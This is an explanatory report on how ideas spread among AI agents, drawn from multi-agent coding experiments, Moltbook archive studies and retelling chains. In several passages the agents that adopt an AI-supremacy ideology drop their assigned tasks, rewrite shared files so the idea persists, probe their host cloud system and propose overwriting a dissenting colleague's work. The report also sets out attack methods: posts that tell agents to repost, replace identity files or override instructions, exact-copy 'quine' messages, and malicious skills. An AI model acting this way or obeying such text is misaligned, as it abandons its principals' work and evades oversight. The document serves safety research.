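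### Six agents on one codebase

In the coding-team experiment, unlike in the virus chain, Papadopoulos and colleagues varied who could talk to whom. Six agents shared one sandbox, a closed-off computer environment where they could do no outside damage. Five were ordinary coding agents. Each took a task from a common queue and could read and write files, run commands, keep notes in a memory file and send private messages to the other agents. The software showed each agent its inbox as it worked.

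The sixth agent's system prompt contained the ideology and the aim of spreading it, instead of the usual instructions. This agent had no task or file access and could only send direct messages, so the idea could initially spread only by persuasion. Every agent ran for 30 turns, and then the judge model scored the memory files of the other five.

The researchers tested two harmless ideologies, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, and two harmful ones, the supremacy of AI systems over people and the dominance of a single country. For the last, they averaged the results of separate versions for China, the United States and Germany. In the open layout, where the seeded agent could write to all five colleagues, the harmless ideas spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents, while the harmful ones generally spread only among the Gemini agents. In the other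 layout, the seeded agent could write to one colleague, and only that colleague could write to the remaining four. Adoption was low for all the ideas in this layout.

To illustrate the drop with invented numbers, suppose the seeded agent persuades 80% of the colleagues it writes to, and a converted colleague persuades 20%. In the open layout, the seeded agent alone produces 5 × 0.8 = 4 adopters. In the restricted one, the expected number is 0.8 × (1 + 4 × 0.2) = 1.44, and one run in five produces none. An idea can therefore spread through most of a small, fully connected team even if its converts are poor at spreading it. Only the restricted layout tests whether the idea spreads itself, because high adoption in the open layout is evidence only that the seeded agent is persuasive.

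In most trials the idea failed at this second hop, though in some the intermediate colleague passed it on to the others. One likely reason is that the search scored each candidate message by adoption in the open layout, where a message could do well by suiting an agent that did nothing but spread the idea. The two senders also differed, since the seeded agent had standing instructions about the idea and no other work, while the agent it converted still had a system prompt about coding and a queue of tasks. The virus chain showed a similar gap between its first agent and later ones. Lost memory can't explain the failure in the coding team, because no agent lost its context until the run was over.

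### What the adopters did

In one run with Haiku agents, most of the team quickly took up the whale idea. The seeded agent proposed a project on listening to whales, and another agent that had started with no interest in whales began sending specifications to the others. The agents wrote code meant to translate whale calls and planned to contact researchers, but couldn't because they had no email. The idea was harmless, but the team spent its time on whales instead of the software it was supposed to write.

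The AI supremacy idea had more serious effects on Gemini 3 Flash agents. Adopters dropped their tasks, wrote manifestos, and changed shared files so that the idea would keep reappearing. Some wrote small programs to copy the text into other files. Such attempts to preserve or spread the idea were much more common than more drastic actions. In the most serious case, agents began probing the cloud system that hosted them. This happened in 1 of 20 trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. None of the actions did any harm outside the experiment.

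Agents that adopted the harmful ideas also tried to change who counted as part of the team. They fairly often discussed converting colleagues that had not joined or removing their influence, and in one case an agent proposed ignoring or overwriting anything a silent colleague produced. Sometimes the seeded agent started these discussions, and sometimes two agents that had both begun as ordinary colleagues did. In the equations above, contacts are a fixed property of the network, but agents that cut off the hold-outs change the network as the idea spreads. Hold-outs are also the most likely to talk a colleague out of the idea or tell a person about it.

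### Teams of a thousand

Six agents is a small team by the standards of late 2026. Early in the year, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions on one shared codebase. In September, dozens of agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic said took a little under two weeks. Two months later, Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported that 1,000 agents running an early version of that model had repeated the proof in 28.7 hours. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* describes another team of more than 1,000 agents that spent eight days writing, testing and reviewing a prototype operating system.

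These demonstrations come from a developer with plenty of computing power. They show what is possible but are little guide to what a typical company runs, since most teams are much smaller. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that people often set up several agents for work that one would do better, and that some customers spent months on elaborate designs before finding that a better prompt for a single agent worked just as well.

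A team of 1,000 does not give each agent 999 contacts. In Martin's experiment, the agents had no tool for direct messages and reached each other through a shared database and a shared store of code. The only structure Anthropic imposed was one lead and 999 helpers, who were told to expect work from the lead and to ask it about unclear tasks. Every agent worked on its own virtual machine with no internet access. Anthropic had tried putting many agents on one machine, but more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Software checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the agents' actions.

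The Russian technology site iXBT gives more detail in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). The lead spent part of its first ten minutes creating five tables in the database, for handing out tasks, publishing plans, exchanging notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. It divided the helpers into groups of 16 or 17, then soon moved nearly all of them onto ten statements that looked manageable. Helpers increasingly created and picked up subtasks without waiting for orders. Towards the end, about 750 of them worked on the hardest remaining statement, which they broke into 2,418 pieces, nested up to ten levels deep.

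For a self-spreading idea, the notes table would be the most useful part of this arrangement, because an entry there can reach every helper that looks up notes on the same problem, even after the holder has stopped running. In the equation, this raises *m* and *s* but probably lowers *p*, because a helper searching for a lemma is busy and reads the entry only for what it says about the proof. The nested subtasks can also carry text a long way from its source in a single afternoon, even if the same helper handles several levels, because a piece at the tenth level depends on descriptions written at the levels above it. No foreign idea is known to have spread in this team, which in any case worked on closed problems and had a proof checker judge every result.

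One experiment gives a rough idea of how often agents talk when they can message each other directly. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) put 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol into the video game Minecraft for three hours and asked them to build a thriving civilisation. The agents had a directory of the whole team, a shared workspace and private messages. They sent about 5,900 messages, an average of 118 per agent, or roughly one every minute and a half. The average number of different partners was lower, since each agent had only 49 others to message and many of the messages went to one agent, Ada. Ada was first in the directory, and the others began asking her for approval although nobody had put her in charge.

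Even if each of those agents wrote to only ten others, it would have well over the two or six contacts needed at the virus chain's rates. A lack of contacts is therefore unlikely to stop an idea in a team whose agents message each other often. The idea is more likely to fail because busy agents take less notice of it, the model refuses it, or the whole team shuts down when the project ends. Contacts are a more serious limit for a personal assistant that works mainly with its owner.

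Agents on a team have less contact through shared code than the team's size suggests. In Anthropic's August study, each swarm of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game, with a forum and a common codebase. For each file an agent worked on, the researchers measured how much had come from other agents. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 changed the same files, but their changes conflicted and few made it into the main version. Those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by mostly keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files considerably and got most of their changes accepted. An idea hidden in a code comment would therefore have had few readers among the older models and more among the Sonnet 5 agents.

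Anthropic expects specialised, coordinated teams to overtake large numbers of agents working separately, which gives developers a reason to encourage contact. The evidence so far is mixed. A team of 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source projects, while separate agents with fixed assignments found 21. But the team used about four times as much text, and roughly half of its finds were outside the code that the separate agents were told to search. Within that code, the two methods cost about the same per flaw. The agents on the forum did build tools for themselves and begin to specialise, which the separate agents could not do together.

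### When everything goes through a lead

Most teams of agents have a leader. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, first tried teams of equals, but found that the agents avoided conflict by making small, safe changes, so none took responsibility for the hard parts. It then gave agents separate roles: a planner, an executor that led the work, workers and a judge. Anthropic recommends a similar pattern to beginners, in which a lead agent starts specialised subagents, gives each a subtask and collects the results.

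Under this arrangement, a worker may have only one contact, the lead, and may exist just long enough to finish one subtask. A worker's idea can then spread only if the lead adopts it. Suppose a team has one lead and 999 workers, and each agent has a 50% chance of adopting an idea. An idea that starts with the lead spreads to about 500 workers in one hop. An idea that starts with a worker spreads to an average of about 250 other workers in two hops (0.5 × 0.5 × 998), but half the time it spreads to none. If the lead has only a 1% chance of adopting the idea, the average falls to about five.

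The lead and the workers may well run different models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic recommended using the expensive Claude Fable 5 to plan and the cheaper Sonnet 5 to carry out the work. On one test of web research, this gave 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost. If the more expensive model also resists foreign ideas better, this arrangement puts the more resistant model in the lead, where resistance helps most. That assumption is doubtful, because Papadopoulos and colleagues found that capability is a poor predictor of resistance.

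A filter also protects less when an agent meets the same idea repeatedly. Suppose 50 workers pick up an idea from a document they all read, and each mentions it in its report to the lead. If each mention has an independent 1% chance of persuading the lead, the lead adopts the idea about 40% of the time. The chances may not be independent, since a lead that has recognised the idea once will probably recognise it again, but a claim repeated by 50 workers can also look like a well-supported finding. Once the lead has adopted the idea, the workers receive it as an instruction from the agent they are supposed to obey. The virus chain can't be used to estimate how much that would raise *p*, because its partners had equal standing.

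Anthropic describes a second setup in which Sonnet 5 runs the task and gets advice from Fable 5, the stronger model, about once. Fable 5 then receives far less of what the agents send each other, so it would be a much less effective filter.

### Longer routes to the agents that matter

In the six-agent team, all the ordinary agents could use the same machine, so an attacker who controlled one had little need to persuade the rest. Larger organisations tend to divide access. One agent might read customers' emails, another edit code, a third approve changes and a fourth pay suppliers. Only the first deals with outsiders. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that in such an organisation a self-spreading idea might be an attacker's only way to reach an agent with a particular permission, possibly several hops away.

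Dividing permissions in this way raises both quantities in the calculation. It adds hops between the outside and the valuable agent, and it adds contacts, because an agent that lacks a permission has to ask one that has it. For instance, the email agent cannot issue a refund, so it writes to the agent that can and explains why one is needed. Giving each agent its own machine, as Martin's team did for practical reasons, has a similar effect. One agent cannot alter another's files directly, so messages and shared records become the main way to influence it.

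Whether distance protects the valuable agent depends on how many contacts each holder of the idea has along the way. If there is a single route of four hops and each succeeds half the time, the idea arrives in about 6% of attempts. If each holder has three new contacts at every hop, with the same success rate, the expected number of holders four hops out is about five, and at least one of them may have the permission. An extra hop makes arrival less likely when each holder passes the idea to fewer than one new agent on average, but adds holders who can pass it on when that average is above one. A security team that adds layers of approval while connecting every layer to a common chat channel could therefore end up worse off.

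Another way to limit an agent's contacts is to restrict the channels it can use. Slack's office chat software applies the same membership rules to agents as to people. According to Slack's *A Code Channel Is Just a Channel*, an agent cannot access a channel it does not belong to, and administrators approve each agent and what it may do. When the agent finishes a task, it archives the channel with a summary, which stays searchable. Membership therefore limits live contacts well, but the archive adds another place where a later reader can find old text.

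New products connect agents that used to work apart. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a move from one person working with one agent to shared workspaces where several people and agents collaborate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) lists other places where different people's agents now interact, including shared chat channels, messages between separate coding sessions, and a food-delivery tool that lets several people's agents fill one basket. In the paper's four simulated settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, and some teams stalled as they grew. Poor results may slow adoption of such arrangements for a while.

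Even a few links between teams can greatly extend an idea's spread. An idea that has taken over a team of 50 can go no further if no one on that team deals with anyone outside it. If one member also works in a channel with another team, the idea can reach a whole new set of contacts once a single agent there adopts it. Agents can also form links that nobody planned. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to have no contact with each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised forum.

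## Open networks of agents and the record of Moltbook

The agents on a team usually work for one owner. An idea can spread among agents with different owners only if they have somewhere to read each other's text. The largest such place so far is Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in late January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook is a human-free Reddit clone where AI agents discuss cybersecurity*, Matt Schlicht of the company Octane AI developed it around OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents. Like Reddit, it has posts, comments, votes and communities for particular topics. People can watch, but only agents are supposed to write there.

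### How agents use the site

To put an agent on Moltbook, a person tells it to read the site's instruction file. The agent registers and receives an access key and a link its owner can use to claim the account. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) explains that the agent then posts by sending a title, a text and the name of a community through an API. The site may first set a test meant to show that the poster is a machine, but a person can pass it by writing a program that uses a language model.

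OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals. On each visit to Moltbook, the agent reads the feed and may vote, comment or post. Early instructions set a minimum of four hours between visits, but by October Moltbook recommended a visit every 30 minutes.

Agents on Moltbook mostly meet through the feed. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) examined about 68,000 first contacts between pairs of agents and found that 85.9% came through new posts with few votes, while only 0.8% came through a direct mention. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time. An agent therefore rarely gets a second chance to persuade the same reader, but a single post can have a great many readers, so an idea could spread even if very few of them adopted it.

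Estimates of Moltbook's size depend on whether one counts registered agents, the people behind them, or the agents that wrote something. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within days of opening, but the security firm Wiz found the site's database unprotected and traced those agents to about 17,000 people. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers nearly 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments up to 6 October 2026, written by about 185,000 agents. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and later fell by more than 90%.

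Meta bought Moltbook in March. By October the site still received roughly 10,000 posts a day but gained only a few dozen new active agents. In Exame's sample, ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts between June and September, up from 6% for the ten busiest accounts in the early phase. Posts also shifted from consciousness and religion towards the engineering and security of agents. The sharpest change came in June, and Exame found no evidence that the purchase caused it.

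### The search for self-spreading ideas

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a public archive of 1.4 million Moltbook posts, which ran to 18 March 2026. They first removed every post that mentioned a cryptocurrency token at the centre of a long spam campaign, which left 0.7 million. They then used a keyword search to find requests to repost something, instructions for agents to change their identity files, and attempts to override agents' instructions. This produced about 35,000 candidate posts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these, by some 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a mind virus.

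Attempts were therefore fairly common, at about three in every thousand posts searched. To find out whether any had worked, the researchers matched them with other posts that contained the same links or unusual names, shared a run of ten words, or had a similar meaning, as measured by a language model's numerical representation of the text. All three methods found essentially the same clusters, which at first looked like ideas spreading through the network.

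The timing of the posts suggested a simpler explanation, that a few promoters were driving each cluster. In each one, one account or a handful wrote most of the posts, and when they stopped, new posts from everyone else soon stopped too. An idea that agents pass to each other can keep spreading after its first promoter stops, because each new holder recruits others. Some agents in these clusters did what a promoter asked, but there was no sign that their own posts then recruited anyone.

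The clearest case was an invitation to post in a community called m/askmoltys. It contained instructions for agents to write about daily life with their owners, add the whole invitation to their future posts, and save the rule in memory. It had all the parts of a self-spreading idea, though its content was harmless. Papadopoulos and colleagues plotted each account's posts over time and found seven accounts that posted at the same steady rate, probably under one person's control. These seven wrote the great majority of the posts. A few other agents copied the invitation, but the copying ended when the seven accounts stopped.

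"Crustafarianism", a mock religion about crabs and the shedding of shells, was a partial exception. One account again wrote most of the posts, but other agents contributed more, and some kept going for a while after the main account slowed down. It is hard to tell how much of this came from agents persuading each other, because the religion was also popular with people, who could have visited its website and told their agents to join. The religion offered a program that replaced an agent's identity and memory files with the religion's texts, but agents other than the main account wrote fewer than ten of the posts that shared the instruction to install it.

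Papadopoulos and colleagues call this a rough analysis, and it could have missed some self-spreading ideas. The keyword search could find only ideas that came with an open request to spread them. The archive contains posts but not agents' files, so an agent could have stored an idea and later passed it on elsewhere. The researchers also set aside half the posts as spam without testing whether agents had copied any of them from each other. The archive covers only the site's first seven weeks, and agents have since written about twice as many posts as it contains. The search is good evidence that no openly self-spreading idea took over Moltbook while the site was at its busiest, but much weaker evidence about subtler ideas or the months since.

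### How much people were driving

We would learn little about agents from even a lasting wave of similar posts if people had told the agents to write them. Li tried to use timing to separate posts that people prompted from posts that agents made on their own. An agent that OpenClaw wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while prompting by hand should make the intervals uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 3 and 5 hours give a coefficient of about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.3.

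Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in the first two weeks, 15.3% fell below 0.5 and 54.8% above 1. The remaining 82% of all agents had posted too little to classify.

Li used the same method to give a sceptical account of six of the themes that had made Moltbook famous. None of their earliest posts came from a clearly regular poster. Talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular posters. The first author of an anti-human manifesto was in the middle range of regularity, but such posts dropped from 0.43% of the total to 0.06% after an outage that forced owners to reconnect their agents. Agents wrote about "my human" because Moltbook's own instructions suggested the topic. The origin of the talk about secret languages remained unclear.

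These results make it likely that people started much of what looked spontaneous, but the percentages are unreliable. Li had no posts of known origin to check the method against, and the style of the posts did not match their timing, so the main check was the outage. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the dates in the paper imply about 68. The paper also contradicts itself on which agents came back first. In one passage, irregular posters make up 87.7% of authors in the first six hours; in another, the regular agents resume before people return. The falls in popularity after the outage may partly reflect people losing interest in the joke.

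Posting on a regular schedule does not show that an agent is acting independently. The seven accounts behind the m/askmoltys invitation posted at a steady rate, so Li's measure would probably class them as autonomous, although one person seems to have run them all. Exame found three accounts in its sample that posted regularly, about every three minutes, which suggests automation but does not show who chose the subject. The measure could also mistake an autonomous agent for one directed by a person, because an agent that runs every four hours and often decides not to post will leave uneven gaps even if its owner does not intervene.

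De Marzo and colleagues accept that nobody can fully verify how autonomous the agents are, but argue that the volume of activity makes direct human control of each interaction implausible. This is compatible with Li's finding, because a person can give an agent one instruction and get a thousand posts from it. To tell whether an idea is self-spreading, researchers need to know whether an agent got it from another agent or from its owner. Neither the total volume of posts nor the regularity of an agent's posts can establish this, but the timing test that Papadopoulos and colleagues applied to each cluster comes closer.

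### Shared phrases and large hubs

*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) examined the spread of text on Moltbook without first picking out suspicious posts. It covered 90,704 agents over the first three weeks and looked for phrases of two to five words that appeared in posts by more than one agent. It found 10,323 such cascades, most of them small and a few very large. Agents were more likely to use a phrase the more often they saw it, but each further exposure added less. However, in a second statistical model, which looked at how soon agents took up a phrase, each additional exposure was associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption.

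A shared phrase, especially one of only two words, is weak evidence that an idea passed between two agents, because both may run the same model or have read the same instruction file. Yee and Koh could not check whether agents shared a model, since the archive doesn't record which model each one runs. They also don't estimate how much of the activity came from people. Their clearest relevant finding is that 93.5% of the agents belonged to a barely active periphery. Most agents that read an idea on Moltbook would therefore have written too little to pass it on.

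Agents in open places do copy what they see. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia found that simple copying accounts for most of the collective structure on a public wiki that agents used in June 2026 (*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, 2026). This kind of copying needs no instruction to spread, and the Moltbook search would not have found it.

De Marzo and colleagues reach a more alarming conclusion. They argue that because engagement on Moltbook is so unequal, there is no minimum transmission rate below which ideas die out, and misinformation could persist indefinitely and reach everyone through the most connected accounts. Their argument rests on a known result about epidemics. In a simple model of a large network, something spreads only if its chance of transmission per contact exceeds a threshold, which is the average number of contacts divided by the average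 of the squared number of contacts. If every account has 12 contacts, the threshold is 12/144, or one in 12. If 99% of accounts have 2 contacts and 1% have 1,000, the average is still about 12, but the threshold falls to about one in 835. The threshold approaches zero as the most connected accounts gain more contacts.

This is hard to reconcile with the archive, where even heavily promoted ideas died out. In the model, everyone infected can pass the infection on equally well, but agents that took up an idea on Moltbook apparently did not produce posts that recruited others. If those agents have almost no chance of passing an idea on, large hubs don't help it spread. De Marzo and colleagues found inequality in comments per post, posts per community and subscribers per community, and these are only a rough guide to who could pass an idea to whom. Their result is better read as a warning that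 the site's structure would offer little protection against an idea that agents could keep passing on.

Reply chains on the site are also short. De Marzo and colleagues found that in discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain was typically three steps, however many comments there were. Li reports that the influence of human-written posts fades within a reply or two, but this figure is based on the number of words in the replies, not their content, so it is a poor measure of whether an idea survived.

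### A laboratory copy

Researchers can't tell from an archive why an idea failed, so Papadopoulos and colleagues built a private imitation of Moltbook called Clawstagram. Six agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro first filled it with ordinary posts and comments. The researchers then adapted the virus chain, in which only an agent's files survive between sessions, so that ideas had to spread through posts.

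Each hop had two stages. In the first, a new agent browsed the site, where the newest post carried the idea, and had to save the idea in its files. The researchers then cleared the agent's context, moved the site's clock forward two hours and added fresh posts. In the second stage, the same agent returned and had to write a post that spread the idea. That post became the starting point for the next agent.

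The researchers used ideas that call for a concrete action, which had spread steadily in direct conversation. They searched extensively for posts that would persuade Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, using the same automated search as before and a second method in which Claude Code read the results and revised the text. Some posts persuaded a first agent, but the idea never spread from there to a second agent, even when the agents started with empty identity files and the requested action was harmless.

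Papadopoulos and colleagues think several things combined to stop the spread. Agents trusted a post less than a message from a partner. Even in direct conversation, adoption fell when the researchers told agents that they were on a social network. Other posts on the site also distracted the agent and influenced what it wrote. By the time an agent wrote its own post, the idea was often too weak to persuade anyone. In one example, the original post described a custom of welcoming newcomers and listed the steps for joining in. The agent that adopted it wrote a long reflection on arrival and consciousness and mentioned the steps only in passing, so readers would have had little reason to take up the custom.

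Spread was easier in the experiment than on the real site in that the idea was always in the newest post, and the researchers believe that this and other simplifications favoured spread overall. Other features worked against it, since few agents used the test site and a returning agent often recognised the same names and may have seen no point in repeating itself. The search could also miss rare successes, because in the virus chain it scored each candidate text on only three encounters per hop. A post that persuades one reader in a hundred would almost always fail that test, but could still spread on a busy site with several hundred readers. The archive partly fills this gap, since its posts had real audiences and still showed no second hop.

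Combining messages with ordinary malicious software worked better. The agent ran a program that copied the idea into its files, so it did not have to copy the idea faithfully itself. The idea completed one hop about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% of the time with GPT-5.4. The same text did not work with Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers did not test further hops. If the 60% rate held, two readers per post would be enough for growth, but the agent's other files might still change what it posted.

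*ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines the same kind of mixture using the full OpenClaw software. As Papadopoulos and colleagues describe it, the attack spreads through conversations in messaging apps and through harmful "skills", add-ons that give an agent new instructions or abilities. Software here helps cause the spread that persuasion failed to cause on Clawstagram. Some of the defences are therefore familiar from computer security, such as limiting what an agent may install and which of the agent's files a program can change.

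### What self-spreading adds for an attacker

The failures on Moltbook may be partly due to a lack of effort. There are easier ways to get agents to read a message than designing one they will pass on. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that self-spreading is worth the effort only where an idea has to travel from agent to agent, which they say is rarely the case today. It doesn't have to in coding teams that share one machine, or on Moltbook, where any post can reach any agent and an attacker can simply write more posts.

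People have done this on a large scale, without needing to persuade any agent to repeat anything. Li found that four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in the early data, nearly all of them on 5 February. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a script. De Marzo and colleagues identified about 34,000 posts that spam accounts had flooded. These were 0.8% of all posts but held about half of the stored comments. *When Agents Talk* (2026) sorts the malicious activity on Moltbook into 74 classes and describes two dedicated spam campaigns.

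Self-spreading is also harder than flooding. An attacker must find a text that works on a given model and, if the content is harmful, get each new agent to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A spammer only needs some readers to act once.

Limits on posting would make flooding harder, though perhaps not by much. Exame reports that Moltbook's public limit is one post every 30 minutes, but one account averaged 410 posts a day, more than eight times that limit. If the site enforced the limit strictly, an attacker would need about 200 accounts to match the site's current total of roughly 10,000 posts a day. The 17,000 people Wiz identified had an average of 88 accounts each, so registering 200 was evidently not difficult in early 2026. Tying every account to a verified person would be a greater obstacle, and an attacker might then gain more from persuading other people's agents to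 post.

Flooding would also reach fewer agents if they came to use many separate networks instead of one public site. An attacker who can post in one company's chat or one group of personal assistants can flood only that network. To spread to the others, the idea would need an agent that belongs to more than one network and chooses to pass it on. Likewise, an agent inside an organisation that takes messages only from a few colleagues will not see public posts, however many there are.

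A self-spreading idea would also be harder to remove than a campaign run from a few accounts. After Moltbook intervened against the four commenting accounts, their share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5%, and the m/askmoltys invitation faded once seven accounts went quiet. An operator can end such campaigns by blocking their source, but an idea that agents pass on themselves has no single source to block. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that once many agents hold such an idea, an operator may have to reset most of them at about the same time, or the remaining holders will spread it again. Suppose each holder passes an idea to 1.5 new agents on average, and an operator clears 90% of the holders but leaves the agents as easy to persuade as before. The remaining 10% could restore the original number in about six rounds of passing it on, or somewhat more as agents without the idea become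 harder to find.

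## How ideas change as agents pass them on

Agents usually restate an idea before they pass it on, so after a few hops it may exist in several forms. These changes can gradually remove the belief that made the idea a concern. Occasionally they produce a version that spreads better than the original.

### How an ideology fades

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured drift by running ideologies through ten hops of the virus chain. An agent stayed in the chain if its files held anything it was likely to pass on, even if that no longer resembled the original ideology. They scored the ideology separately by questioning the agent. In some runs, that score fell from hop to hop while newcomers kept adopting the idea at about the same rate.

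One message, developed for Gemini 3 Flash agents, promoted American dominance. Early holders told newcomers that agents could exist and act freely only because of American technology. Late holders no longer mentioned America and explained that agents depend on the stability of the processors and operating system they run on, which is close to ordinary advice about computer infrastructure. Another message, developed for Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, argued for AI rights. Early holders asked each newcomer to write down a position on the rights and moral standing of AI systems, then make the next agent the same offer. Among late holders, the argument had become a ritual of mutual recognition, in which each promised to treat the next agent as real and asked it to do the same, while stating that this was not a claim that the agent was real.

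Papadopoulos and colleagues identify two reasons ideas change as agents pass them on. Agents put the idea in their own words, which shortens it and often makes it more acceptable to them. They also mix it with their standing instructions, which for many agents still include the default text of their identity file. In a chain that began with the idea of AI supremacy, an agent late in the chain introduced itself as resourceful and direct, two traits from OpenClaw's default text. It was waiting for people to set its goals and offered to write monitoring scripts in the meantime.

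The drive to pass something on outlasted the ideology partly because agents stayed in the chain only if they kept the request to spread it, whether or not they kept the belief itself. A real network would filter ideas in the same way, since an idea reaches the tenth hop only if an agent at the ninth chose to pass it on.

Short tests are bad at detecting this kind of fading. The researchers had selected these messages for keeping their ideology over two hops, but many lost it over longer chains. As a hypothetical example, if each retelling preserves 90% of the content, two hops preserve 81% but ten preserve only 35%.

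### Exact copying and its price

Most of the messages that kept their content over ten hops included instructions for the receiving agent to copy at least part of the text word for word and send it on, rather than retell it. Papadopoulos and colleagues compare these messages to quines, which are computer programs that output only their own source code. The instructions act as the program, and an agent runs it by following them.

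When agents paraphrase an idea, each works from the previous agent's version, so changes accumulate. Copying prevents this drift because every agent receives the same text. An agent may still refuse the text or forget to send it, but those failures lower the transmission rate without changing the content. The ideas that called for a concrete action all relied on copying, which is why they spread at a steady rate after the second hop. Nobody told the automated search to favor copying, but the messages that survived it tended to include instructions to copy them exactly.

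Such a message is easy to recognise because it has to carry its full text at every hop, along with an open request to store and forward it. People have long been wary of chain letters, and models can recognise the pattern too. A monitor can find copies by looking for repeated runs of words, though it would miss a loose paraphrase. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the request to spread had to be explicit and central to the message, because with anything weaker agents soon stopped passing it on. A warning that describes such requests therefore covers every message that worked. When the researchers repeated their search against agents that carried a warning, one version of the cryptocurrency message used much subtler language about spreading, but it managed a single hop only about 5% of the time.

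This may reflect the search method more than what is possible. A language model wrote the candidate messages, and nearly all of them explicitly asked agents to spread the idea. The researchers do not rule out subtler messages that lead agents to spread an idea without asking them to.

### What survives a hundred retellings

Studies of ordinary text give independent evidence about what retelling removes. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through chains of 100 retellings by Gemini 3 Flash. At each step, the model received the previous text and a request to share its important parts with the next AI agent, with no memory of earlier steps. They ran each chain 100 times.

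| What they measured | At the start | After 100 retellings |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked details in a news story | 26 | 8.8 |
| Length of the story in words | 195 | about 50 |
| Gap between the most and least assertive of ten texts (10-point scale) | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Viewpoints still present in a balanced discussion | 3 | 0.9 |
| Discussions that still acknowledged a trade-off | 100% | 59% |
| Angry posts still mainly angry | 100% | 94% |
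| Disgusted posts still mainly disgusted | 100% | 4% |

Most of the lost detail disappeared in the first 20 retellings, and the story barely changed after that. The name of the town survived in every chain. Quotations, percentages and hedges had half-lives of one to three retellings, so a statement that a budget was "likely to increase" soon lost the word "likely". But the model also made absolute claims milder. In the test of assertiveness, ten texts about artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolute at the start, and all of them ended near 4.4 out of 10.

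Disagreement faded in a similar way. A text that attributed three views of data privacy to the people who held them tended to become a framework with numbered considerations, though it took sides only slightly more than before. When Ghafouri and Ferrara put four arguments about a policy in one text, the two that people usually find persuasive kept 25% of their key points on average, and the two weaker ones kept 14%. This gap mostly disappeared when agents passed on each argument separately. An ideology with several tenets might therefore lose its weaker ones first, because they compete with the stronger ones for space.

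These results fit the drift in the virus chain, where extreme positions also became milder. The fit is imperfect, because "Riverside" survived every retelling of the news story, while "American" vanished from a message about American dominance. This is probably because a town's name helps a reader follow the news, whereas the nation was the part of the ideology that agents found hardest to accept.

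Much of the shortening probably happened because the agents were asked to share the important parts, which invites a summary. All the chains used one model, and several findings rest on a single source text. Only one post represented disgust, for example, and different wording might have lasted longer. The chains also don't show whether agents would pass the text on unprompted, because the researchers told every agent to do so.

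After 100 retellings, 96% of the anxious posts were still anxious. The researchers then had the model rewrite each text for a human reader. In that version, only 27% of those posts were still anxious, and more than half had become hopeful. Someone who learns what agents are discussing by asking one of them could therefore miss the alarm in the messages agents send each other.

How far a text moves depends on how much freedom the agent has. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 retellings on older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They told the agents to rephrase a text, to take inspiration from it or to continue it, and looked for attractors, states towards which different texts converge. To find them, they fitted a straight line:

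final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

The value might be a text's length or its toxicity. Texts that start apart stay apart if *s* is close to 1, but all end near *I* if *s* is close to 0. The pull toward *I* was stronger under more open-ended instructions, and stronger for toxicity than for length. An agent deciding for itself how to present an idea to a stranger has a lot of freedom, so its version should move a long way, while an agent asked for an exact copy has almost no freedom.

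### Consciousness, persistence and resonance

Models that talk freely drift towards particular subjects even when nobody has given them an idea to spread. A February 2026 blog post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes 30-turn conversations between two copies of a model that were invited to discuss anything. GPT-5.2 kept designing systems and procedures, even when its system prompt forbade this, and when asked to chat about climbing, it turned to technical diagnosis. Claude models tended to discuss their own awareness and then exchange long farewells. OLMo, an open model, had no consistent subject. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) also reports stable behaviours that do not depend on the topic.

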